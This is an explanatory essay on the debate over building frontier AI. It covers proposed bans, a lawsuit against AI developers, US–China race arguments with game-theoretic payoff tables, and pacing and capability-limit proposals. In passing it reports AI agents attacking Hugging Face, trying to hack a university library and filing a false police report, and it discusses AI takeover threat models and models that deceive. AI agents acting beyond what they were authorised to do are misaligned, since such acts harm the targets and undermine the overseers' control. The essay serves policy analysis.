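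Some critics on LessWrong say that no one should build frontier AI. One of their reasons is that people are bad at predicting the consequences of their actions, particularly when they stand to get rich, and that firm rules against lying or killing protect them from their own clever arguments. The break-even condition illustrates this worry. It contains four numbers that nobody knows, and a company can get a favourable answer by being a little too optimistic about any of them.

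Defenders reply that ordinary moral rules developed in a world where leaving people alone usually left them safe, and that a rule that makes extinction more likely no longer serves its purpose. I think they are right to ask whether the rule still serves its purpose, but their reply is not enough to support the company's case, because the only evidence that the rule makes extinction more likely is the company's own estimate.

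The critics also doubt that staying out would leave rivals unchanged. They point out that companies almost never abandon a business worth billions on ethical grounds, so if Anthropic closed because it feared causing human extinction, the announcement might frighten the public, legislators and its competitors' staff far more than another essay would. Karnofsky expects the competitors to be delighted. Both predictions are guesses, because no frontier developer has ever closed for this reason.

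A law that held every developer to the ceiling would avoid most of this problem, because it would also stop the rival with the 30% risk from building. The threshold argument is therefore much stronger as advice to governments than to a single company whose competitors will ignore it.

### One rule for every company

Critics on LessWrong also say they can see no principle that would let Anthropic, but no one else, build a technology that might end humanity. The obvious candidate is that a company may build if it is more careful than its competitors. Suppose five companies would run risks of 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30% of ending humanity. If each may build as long as it is safer than at least one other, four of the five may build, and the fifth will probably find a foreign company that it considers less safe. If only the safest may build, one company qualifies, but several will claim to be the safest.

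Yet societies allow some people to do dangerous things that others may not. Qualified surgeons may operate on patients, and licensed companies may run nuclear power stations. These permissions are fair because anyone who meets the standard can have one and because someone other than the applicant judges whether the standard is met. The parity argument is therefore an objection to a company granting itself permission, but not to licensing.

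Parity alone doesn't show that no one should build frontier AI. A rule that lets everyone build treats all companies alike, and so does a rule that holds them all to a common limit. To get from equal treatment to a ban, critics need the ceiling, or something like it, to show that no company currently meets the standard.

Defenders sometimes compare AI with nuclear weapons, because a person can believe that no country should have them and still not want her own country to disarm alone. But a nuclear arsenal is supposed to protect its owner by deterring attacks, and deterrence can't stop a rival from accidentally losing control of its AI. The comparison works better if a careful company's AI could defend people against a badly built one, as Amodei expects.

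### What waiting would cost

If a ban applied to everyone, the careful company could no longer argue that someone worse would take its place, but it could still argue that people would die without the benefits AI might have brought. Common Dreams reported that Amodei mentions the "great benefits" of AI among his reasons for calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

The case for delaying superintelligence depends heavily on the size of its benefits, as some rough arithmetic shows. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence prevented all of those deaths as soon as it arrived, which is far too generous an assumption, a year's delay would mean 60 million more deaths. One percentage point of extinction risk amounts to about 82 million expected deaths, counting only people alive today, so the delay would be worth it if it lowered the risk by about three quarters of a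 point.

A permanent ban is harder to justify on the same assumptions. A 15% risk of extinction amounts to about 1.2 billion expected deaths. If superintelligence would prevent all 60 million deaths that occur each year, a ban would allow 1.2 billion deaths in roughly twenty years. If it would prevent only a tenth of them, reaching that total would take about two hundred years.

These sums leave out everyone who would have been born later, and counting them would make extinction look far worse. They also count no medical benefit from AI while the ban lasts, which is unlikely because a ban on superintelligence need not stop researchers from using weaker systems. Even so, the sums show that opponents of building have a better case for waiting than for never building, unless they think, like Yudkowsky and Soares, that today's methods would almost certainly kill everyone and that no better methods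 are in sight.

Someone persuaded by the consent argument would object to doing these sums at all, because they weigh a dying patient's gain against a healthy child's loss as if both belonged to one person. But a ban also imposes a wait on people who did not agree to it, such as the woman with cancer.

### The bill to outlaw superintelligence

Sanders and Casar announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. His stated reasons come close to the consent argument. His office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him as saying, "The American people and people throughout the world must determine that future."

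The bill would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence, but its sponsors changed the definition of that term within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary Sanders and Casar published on the day of the announcement, defined it as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some models already on sale might have met that definition. According to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the bill as introduced covered AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity, however narrow its other abilities.

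A developer may not know whether a model fits either description until after training it. The bill also contains a temporary pause based on training compute, which is easier to measure. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the pause in the House version generally applies to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence could adjust each year. Until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that had not already been released. Slow hiring could therefore prolong the pause for years.

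Under the bill, individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence and to using tools such as export controls. Without such agreements, the ban would stop American companies but leave developers in China and elsewhere free to continue. The United States would then have the same problem as a careful company that is the only one to obey a limit.

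The Senate bill, S. 5493, dates from 23 September and the House bill, H.R. 10538, from the following day. Both went to committee, and neither has become law. If they do not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Casar was still campaigning for the ban on 30 November, and Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, wants her party to put it at the top of its agenda. The bills' supporters would also have to contend with President Trump, who told the United Nations on the day before the bill's introduction, "We will only encourage superintelligence" (Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*).

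### The lawsuit to halt development

On 12 November 2026, four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in the San Francisco Superior Court. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a Californian statute that, despite its name, lets courts stop business practices that break other laws. The plaintiffs say that the companies are creating a public nuisance and violating the state's policies on safe AI development and unauthorised access to computers. They also cite a Californian law that bars AI developers from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

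People who argue that no one should build frontier AI draw much of their evidence from the companies' own warnings. Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI* quotes the complaint's response to the claim that powerful AI is coming anyway: "No other industry is allowed to treat its own development of unsafe products" as inevitable.

The complaint also lists past incidents, including the July attack by OpenAI's agents, an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. These help the plaintiffs because they are not speculative, but they are far smaller than the catastrophe that would justify a freeze. A judge could accept that all of them happened and order the companies to contain their agents better, without stopping them from building new models.

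Athrappully reports that the groups want an injunction barring each company from developing or deploying anything more capable than its own best current model. People could keep using the models they have, but whichever company was ahead on the day of the order would keep its lead. The injunction also would not bind Alibaba, DeepSeek or Mistral, which are not defendants. The plaintiffs may have had little choice, since a court can only give orders to the parties before it, but the injunction would not set one rule for every company. The press has not yet reported a ruling.

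State governments have asked courts for narrower orders. According to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, eight states want to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. Florida has asked a judge to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight, and the motion was still pending in mid-November. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied to Florida that the company had already paused training its most capable models and wanted policies "that apply to the entire AI industry – not just one company".

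## The case for winning the race

People who want the United States to win the AI race object to limits that apply to only one country, much as OpenAI objects to limits that apply to only one company. They argue that if American developers stop and Chinese developers continue, the dangerous technology will still be built, and a rival government will control it.

The argument has a national version and a democratic version. In the national version, the country that leads in AI gains decisive military and economic power, so a country that holds back hands that power to a rival. In the democratic version, keeping authoritarian states from leading matters more than which company leads. Supporters of the two versions tend to want the same policy towards China, but they can disagree about what the winner may do with its power.

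### Power for the country that leads

The Trump administration holds something close to the national version. Its 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and must not lose that lead, according to Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026).

The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct the reasoning before they attack it. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work, and it rests on four assumptions:

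1. Developers can build AGI, or something nearly as powerful, soon.
2. A country that controls AGI while its competitors do not gains a "decisive strategic advantage", enough superiority to dominate the world completely.
3. Every other country's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
4. Some rival is already racing to AGI, or probably will.

The argument rests mainly on the prospect of a decisive advantage. Amodei does not hold the national version of the argument, but he illustrates such an advantage in his June essay on policy. He imagines a country with 100 million AI "geniuses" that assigns 10 million each to military strategy, drone production and weapons research. He thinks a nation three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War.

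Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar case in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought superintelligence would give a military advantage that perhaps only nuclear weapons could match. Because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, a small lead could grow quickly. A country that waited for proof of the danger might then be unable to catch up, which is probably the best reason to race before there is proof.

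A Chinese official could adopt all of this word for word. The national version of the argument gives each great power a self-interested reason to win, but it gives a Brazilian or a Kenyan no reason to prefer one winner to another.

### Keeping the lead from authoritarian states

The democratic version does offer such a reason. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) argues that dictators have always depended on people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI could end that dependence. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd and police can choose to ignore an offense, but a government would not need either if it had machines that obeyed it. The paper's main example of where this leads is Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications.

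Amodei wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips and chipmaking equipment among its members and denies them to adversaries. Countries that are not natural allies could join if they met its standards, which would include rejecting AI-powered repression. Ideally, the whole world would eventually join. He also wants to limit how democracies use AI at home, for example by banning the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons. Anyone who argues that democracies should win the race has to care about such limits, since an American government that used AI to repress Americans would defeat the purpose of winning.

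Anthropic also argues that if Chinese laboratories are close behind, American companies will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate. It thinks Chinese laboratories are less careful, and reports that only 3 of 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In a test by an American government body, a DeepSeek model obeyed 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Anthropic, which cites these figures, competes with the laboratories it criticises, and the test measured resistance to misuse, not the risk of losing control.

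Other writers find the geopolitical argument poorly supported. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, and why factories, energy and alliances would suddenly matter so little. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compared Anthropic's paper to religious dogma. These objections are weaker against the worry about repression, because a government can use AI against its own citizens without being ahead of other countries. For the same reason, though, an American lead might not protect those citizens.

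Amodei combines the democratic version of the argument with a call to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he calls building AI too fast reckless and recommends pacing, or slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he insists that the slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. The two positions are consistent as long as the democracies are far enough ahead to slow down without losing their lead.

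### The view that delay costs lives

Some people want AI developed faster because they think its risks are overstated. Marc Andreessen, an American venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI, argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that AI is code that people build, own and control, and he called the idea that it might decide to kill them superstition. He expected AI to speed up economic growth and raise wages. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, also from 2023, he wrote that people would die if AI were slowed at all, because it could prevent many common causes of death.

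Amodei accepts much of this. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He and Andreessen disagree mainly about the size of the risk. By the rough estimate given earlier, a year's delay is worth the lives lost if it lowers the risk of extinction by about three quarters of a percentage point. Someone who puts the whole risk at a tenth of a point would therefore reject a year's delay even if it removed the risk entirely.

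Andreessen's confidence in human control looks weaker since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents did not need to be conscious, or to hate anyone, to do something their makers had not authorised. He could still answer that this was a familiar kind of security failure and that nobody died. But his argument depends on the risk staying small as the systems become much more capable, and the claim that people own and control the code doesn't establish that.

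### Against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that acting mainly to get AGI before anyone else is in nobody's interest, not even the winner's. They think supporters of racing in this sense underrate the risks, overrate the prize and neglect the alternatives.

They list five ways in which AI could kill 100 million people or do comparable harm. AI systems with the wrong goals could seize power, or people could use obedient systems to seize it. A country that feared defeat could start a preventive war. Rapid disruptions could accumulate until society broke down, and competition could lead people to hand over control to AI gradually. Racers usually hope that technical research will make AI do what its developers intend, but that would remove only the danger of systems with the wrong goals. Addressing the other dangers requires laws, treaties and institutions, which take time to build.

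Racing also makes the technical research less useful. A test that shows a model is dangerous helps only if the developer can then stop, and a developer in a race may feel that it can't. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that safety research sometimes needs more capable models to study, but a better language model would not get a treaty through a parliament any faster.

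They doubt that being first would bring domination. If AI improved in numbered levels, a country at level 30 might easily overpower one at level 15, but not one at level 29. Rivals can stay close by stealing models, and a rival that feared defeat could sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. Extremely fast self-improvement might open a wide gap, but it would also make the leading country more likely to lose control of its own AI.

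Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider deterrence and cooperation as alternatives to racing. Under deterrence, countries would threaten to sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure whether this is wise, since it could end in a nuclear crisis. They are more confident about cooperation, which could mean shared safety research, common rules or an agreement not to build AGI for now, with inspections and sanctions to discourage cheating.

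They track the argument in tables of payoffs. The table below gives the value to one country of each outcome, where higher is better:

| Outcome | Racers' view | After counting the risks | After doubting the prize | With cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

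The racers see this as a prisoner's dilemma. With cooperation it becomes a stag hunt, in which two hunters who work together catch a stag, but a hunter who waits for the stag while the other chases a hare gets nothing.

The numbers only rank the outcomes. Even allowing for the doubts about the prize, a country never does worse by racing than by holding back. It gets 3 either way if its rival holds back, and racing gets it 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. Holding back becomes attractive only when cooperation raises the value of mutual restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention the exception in a footnote. Extinction may be worse than domination by a rival, in which case racing a rival could be worse than letting it race alone.

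### Three ways to lose

The philosophers Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung returned to the subject with the political scientist Matthew Rendall in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall et al., 2026). They name three ways a country that races can lose. Its rival may win, the race may cause a war, or both countries may lose control of what they build.

Their most original point about war is that governments can count missiles but not AI capability, so each side may believe it would win. A race would also add to the tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. They are careful not to exaggerate the danger of a preventive attack, since leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and China and the United States both have nuclear weapons. The danger would grow if one side could see that the other's AI was improving itself very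 rapidly.

Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they cite research that found that the story of a Chinese race came almost entirely from people and organisations tied to the United States. Anthropic, however, points to the tens of billions of dollars that Beijing has spent on AI and chips. Both could be right, because a government can spend heavily on AI for its factories and army without trying to reach superintelligence first. If China is not racing, American talk of a race might provoke it to start.

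Some supporters of winning the race want the United States to share what it learns about controlling AI, since no country gains when its rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

### What defenders can reply

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no stand on whether a country should race if its rival is certain to race whatever it does. They call that situation unrealistic, because restraint by one side makes restraint by the other more likely. But a government may worry that its rival will race without being certain of it. If one takes the payoffs with cooperation literally, a country does better by holding back only when its rival has more than a one in three chance of holding back too. The threshold is lower if the country's restraint influences its rival, and higher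 if the country puts less value on cooperation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not try to estimate how likely cooperation is, and they admit that there are few concrete proposals for enforcing it.

Defenders can also argue that a wide lead is safer than a close race. Aschenbrenner thought the leader could use part of its lead for extra safety work at the most dangerous moment and could press others to accept common rules. Anthropic likewise expects talks with China to go better if the United States is far ahead. On this view, the leader keeps its lead mainly by denying chips to its rival. It therefore need not rush, and much of the case against haste no longer applies.

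Rendall and colleagues answer that a leader must want to use its lead this way. They see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence would be under control, and they fear that an American monopoly could produce a dictator at home. This is a serious problem for the national version, which treats any slowing as help to the rival and so gives the leader no reason to use its lead for safety. The problem is less serious for the democratic version, provided that the lead is large enough and the government is willing to use it.

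### How large a lead, and how long a delay

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is about six to seven months behind the United States. In its May paper, Anthropic put the gap at "at least several months" and said such estimates were uncertain. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, found in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months.

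Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and China keeps up its pace whatever American companies do. If those companies work at half speed, China catches up after fourteen months, and American AI is then seven months behind where it would otherwise have been. If they slow down by only a quarter, China needs 28 months to catch up, but the total delay is still seven months. The lead therefore sets the longest delay that someone who holds this view can accept. Anyone who wants to keep a three-month lead can accept a delay of only four months.

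Amodei says an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. A seven-month lead over China is too short to allow that much delay unless China slows down as well.

ChinaTalk's article argues that China would slow to some extent if American companies did, because Chinese developers save effort by copying American methods that already work and by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Without such help, China would be about 13 to 14 months behind. If American companies worked at half speed and China, with less to copy, fell to three quarters of its pace, a seven-month lead would last 28 months and allow a 14-month delay. Those speeds are only an illustration, but the article concludes that limits on American companies' computing power or on their use of AI in research would use up a good part of the lead,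 but not all of it. Holding finished models back for longer tests would reduce the lead less, because the companies could keep improving them in private while their rivals had nothing new to copy.

A gap in months may also be the wrong measure. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) puts more weight on computing power, and says the United States has nine times as much as China. More chips mean more AI systems working in research, the economy and the armed forces. He considers the objection that China might pool its chips while the United States could not. If nine American companies had equal shares and China put all its chips into one project, that project would have as much computing power as each American company.

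### Buying time with export controls

Export controls can extend America's lead over China without making American companies move faster. The United States restricts sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Without enough chips, Chinese developers have to run fewer experiments, train smaller models and serve fewer customers. Anthropic's Chhabra (2025) told the Senate that access to these chips and machines was the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

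The export controls on chips have large gaps. In its paper, Anthropic cites a criminal case over servers worth $2.5 billion that the defendants allegedly diverted to China. Chinese companies can also rent banned chips in data centres in South-East Asia, because American law covers the sale of a chip but not remote access to it. Anthropic wants the government to close these routes and act against distillation, and it thinks the United States could then secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. That lead would be long enough for the delay Amodei wants, even if China did not slow down.

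The Trump administration has sometimes moved the other way, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which is hard to reconcile with a policy of winning at all costs. But stricter controls also carry risks, since a larger American lead gives China more reason to fear defeat and to race, or in an extreme case to attack. Controls provide more time for safety only if China does not respond by taking greater risks.

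China's public response to Amodei's call was hostile. Alberto attributes the phrase "Cold War playbook" to Xi Jinping. The Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to preserve an American monopoly and to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". The accusation had a basis, because Amodei's plan would deny China chips while asking it, eventually, to join a global slowdown. But the newspaper objected to who would control the technology, so China might still accept a limit that bound both countries equally.

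## The case for one limit on every developer

A limit that bound both countries, or every company, would answer the complaint that restraint only helps rivals. Supporters of a common limit think a developer may keep building while its rivals do, but must seek rules that bind everyone and must slow down once its rivals do.

A trawler owner might reason the same way about overfishing. He believes the fleet is emptying the sea, but he keeps fishing because the stock would collapse even if he stopped. If that is really his reason, he should vote for quotas and keep to his own once the other boats keep to theirs. Anthropic's bet requires a developer only to be careful, but this position also requires it to work to end the race that justifies its taking part.

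### When each side would rather hold back

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' situation in the usual way, as a prisoner's dilemma. Carlsmith thinks this may make the situation look harder than it is. In his 2026 essay on "capability restraint", his term for slowing or limiting how capable AI becomes, he points out that in a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by racing even if it is certain the other will hold back. In an assurance game, such as the stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back if it can trust the other to do so.

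Carlsmith's example has two countries, but it works equally well for two companies, A and B. If A builds superintelligence first, the risk of extinction is 50%. If B does, A expects the risk to be 60%. If neither rushes, the risk falls to 10%. To turn these risks into payoffs, suppose that A values survival at 100 in a world it leads, 40 in a world B leads and 70 in a world they share. Extinction is worth nothing, and if both race, each has an even chance of being first. These values are only illustrative, but they give A the following payoffs:

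| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 63 | 16 |
| A races | 50 | 33 |

If B holds back, A gets 63 (90% of 70) by holding back too and only 50 by racing. If B races, A does better to race. If B has the same incentives, it is stable for both to hold back and also stable for both to race.

Now suppose that going slowly together reduces the risk only to 40%. Each developer's payoff from joint restraint falls from 63 to 42, and A does better by racing even if it trusts B completely. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both would still prefer 42 each to the 33 they get when both race. With these values, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma when the risk under joint restraint rises above about 29%. The case for a common limit therefore depends partly on how much safer researchers could make AI with the extra time.

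Carlsmith also mentions that two racers may add to the danger, because both systems get built and either might fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of surviving both is 50% of 40%, or 20%. That chance is worth 14 to A, less than the 16 it gets by leaving B to race alone, so A should hold back regardless of what B does.

In the game in the table, A does better by holding back only if it is at least 57% confident that B will hold back too. With more rivals, A needs more confidence in each. If A has four rivals who decide independently, and a single defector would do as much damage as B does in the table, A has to be about 87% confident in each, and few companies trust their competitors that much.

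Trust also doesn't help with the kind of rival Karnofsky has in mind. Such a rival does not want to slow down at all, so only an enforceable rule would restrain it.

### OpenAI's Charter and the staff letter

In its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before it did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The company was worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for adequate precautions. It planned to settle the details case by case, but suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

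OpenAI's promise to join a rival project would end the race between them. But OpenAI would decide whether the rival was close enough to building AGI and safe enough, and few companies think their closest rival is the careful one. The promise also has no effect when OpenAI is ahead.

Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who used to work at OpenAI. A day after it was published, thezvi counted 1,224 signatories in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* and wrote that the letter noticeably increased his hope that people would survive AI. The programmer Simon Willison later gave the number as 1,324 on his weblog.

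The signatories believed that the leading companies could be close to automating AI research. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight (quoted by the blogger Reece, 2026). They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. As Fortune (2026) reports, they said the world lacked the technical and governance tools to pace progress across the whole frontier, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop them.

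Carlsmith calls this "building the brakes". The tools he discusses include chips that report their location and records that would let an inspector check what a company trained. They matter because a country that cannot tell whether another is keeping an agreement has little reason to keep it itself. The letter was easier to sign than a promise to stop, since someone who thinks AI should go faster this year can still want a way to slow it down later.

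OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. According to Axios, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording and that pacing was "in everyone's interest". If he meant it, the companies' situation is closer to an assurance game than to a prisoner's dilemma.

The letter did not say what pacing would involve. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published the following week, uses the term to mean controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction may build AIs above a specified level of capability. Someone then has to set the level and check who has reached it. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body for AI. Such a body could write one set of tests for every developer, but it would create trust only if it could also detect who was failing them.

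### Amodei's three steps

In his essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei asked companies to slow down, not just to prepare for a slowdown. He had thought earlier calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He compared this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and attack computer systems, so researchers can learn from what goes wrong with them.

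Two things changed his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. If this led to full recursive self-improvement, AI systems would design and build more capable successors with little or no human involvement. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which he thinks every frontier company should treat as if it had happened to them.

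His plan has three steps, which need not come in strict order:

1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators continuing access, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other complies.

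The evaluators matter more to a common limit than their modest place in the plan suggests. Amodei calls them the key step in making any pacing commitment verifiable and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. In the game above, they would make A more confident that B was holding back. A company can also let them in without waiting for anyone else.

For the second step, *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the American law firm Holland & Knight, gives a checkpoint as an example. A model that could break into computer systems on its own at a certain rate would have to pass specified alignment tests before its developer could continue. The paper adds that companies might limit the computing power they use for training, or their use of AI to improve AI.

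Amodei prefers regulation to a voluntary pact. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes him as writing that regulation is the most effective method because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". The Indian Express reports that he also wants companies to start setting standards together now, because laws take time.

### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November, Amodei set out what such a law should contain. His five principles would apply to companies whose models are at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report, describes them in some detail:

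1. Risk assessment: developers would have to assess the risks before they release a model, when they begin training a new frontier model and when they begin using one internally. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
2. Testing and auditing: a government agency, or a third party that the government licenses, would test models and audit developers. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to society, the authorities could block its release, training or internal use under a set procedure.
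3. Embedded evaluators: every developer would have to admit them.
4. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement: a developer would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. The responsible agency could extend the wait.
5. Pacing the frontier: if a model reached a certain level of capability without meeting the safety and security standards for that level, the authorities could block its training or deployment.

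The waiting period would slow fast developers much more than slow ones. Suppose a company takes six months to produce each generation and normally uses each new model to start on the next one immediately. A wait of two to three months would stretch the cycle to eight or nine months, slowing progress by a quarter to a third. If AI later shortens the six months to one, the same wait would slow progress by two thirds to three quarters. Even a company whose AI could design its successor overnight would produce only about four to six generations a year. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* compares the shorter wait that Anthropic is trying out to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the reaction under control.

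The limit applies only to a model that is much more capable than the last, so a company could try to avoid it by improving its models in many small steps. A regulator would have to add up the steps, which would require a reliable measure of capability.

Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum, leaving states free to go further in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they comply with the law. thezvi agrees on both points but notes that the major developers already test their models before release, so a law that requires tests achieves little unless a bad result has consequences. Amodei would let the agency block a model, which would work only if the agency was willing to use that power against a very large company.

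thezvi also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. Amodei's worry about authoritarian states getting ahead would then disappear, but his other reasons for rejecting a pause would remain. thezvi suspects that he would oppose even a universal pause. If so, Amodei wants everyone to share a speed limit, and he disagrees with the supporters of a ban about more than what rivals would do.

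### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal a few hours after Amodei's. They want to limit how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people, because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. The limit could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. They also want developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI thinks the test for the first threshold should be whether people can still monitor what the models are doing.

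OpenAI proposes to measure capability mainly by perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next word in a text, and a lower score is better. If the model gives each correct word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight words. In general, perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct words.

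Perplexity is attractive as a measure because it is a single number and developers already use it. But it depends on the text and on how the model divides it into pieces, so one company's figure may be hard to compare with another's. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, Pachocki admits this and also that the measure misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore make a model considerably more capable without moving closer to a perplexity limit. Diario TI also notes that OpenAI calculates its figures with internal code, which outsiders cannot check.

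OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would verify that developers respected it or what would happen to those that did not. Altman and Brockman expect developers to agree on the standards and do not give governments a specific role, whereas Amodei wants legislation. Leaving the details to the companies is hard to reconcile with their view that society should decide. Their statement also differs in spirit from OpenAI's 2018 Charter, in which the company was prepared to stop competing with a safer rival and help it finish. OpenAI now wants many companies to keep competing under the same standards.

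### What restraint can achieve

Carlsmith's general argument for restraint is that developers may need years to make the next generation of AI safe, and that people could permanently lose control of it if developers do not take that time. He thinks anyone who accepts this possibility but rejects slowing down is, in effect, planning to die if it happens.

A company can restrain itself without anyone else's agreement. But a company that is ahead can hold back only while its lead lasts, and if it drops out of the race, the remaining companies continue to create the risk. Carlsmith therefore wants restraint that covers all of them.

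He is fairly hopeful that national regulation could restrain the companies within one country. Each company would give a neutral regulator a safety case, a detailed argument that its next system is safe enough, and could not continue without approval. The companies could still compete and keep their methods secret from one another. The regulator would not have to build AI itself, just as America's aviation authority certifies aircraft without making them.

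A neutral regulator is harder to find when developers are in different countries. International inspectors might have to study an American company's most valuable methods to judge its safety case. If some inspectors were Chinese, or secretly worked for China, the US government would expect the Chinese government to obtain those methods. A treaty that stopped every developer would avoid this problem, but it would provide no way to approve a safe system.

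Cheating would also become easier over time. A treaty could count large data centres, which are expensive and hard to hide, but better algorithms let a project do more with fewer chips. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would take a little over two years to match a leader that had paused. With a hundredth, it would take about four and a half years. The pause might slow research on algorithms, or AI might speed it up. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could prevent the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, but perhaps not for decades.

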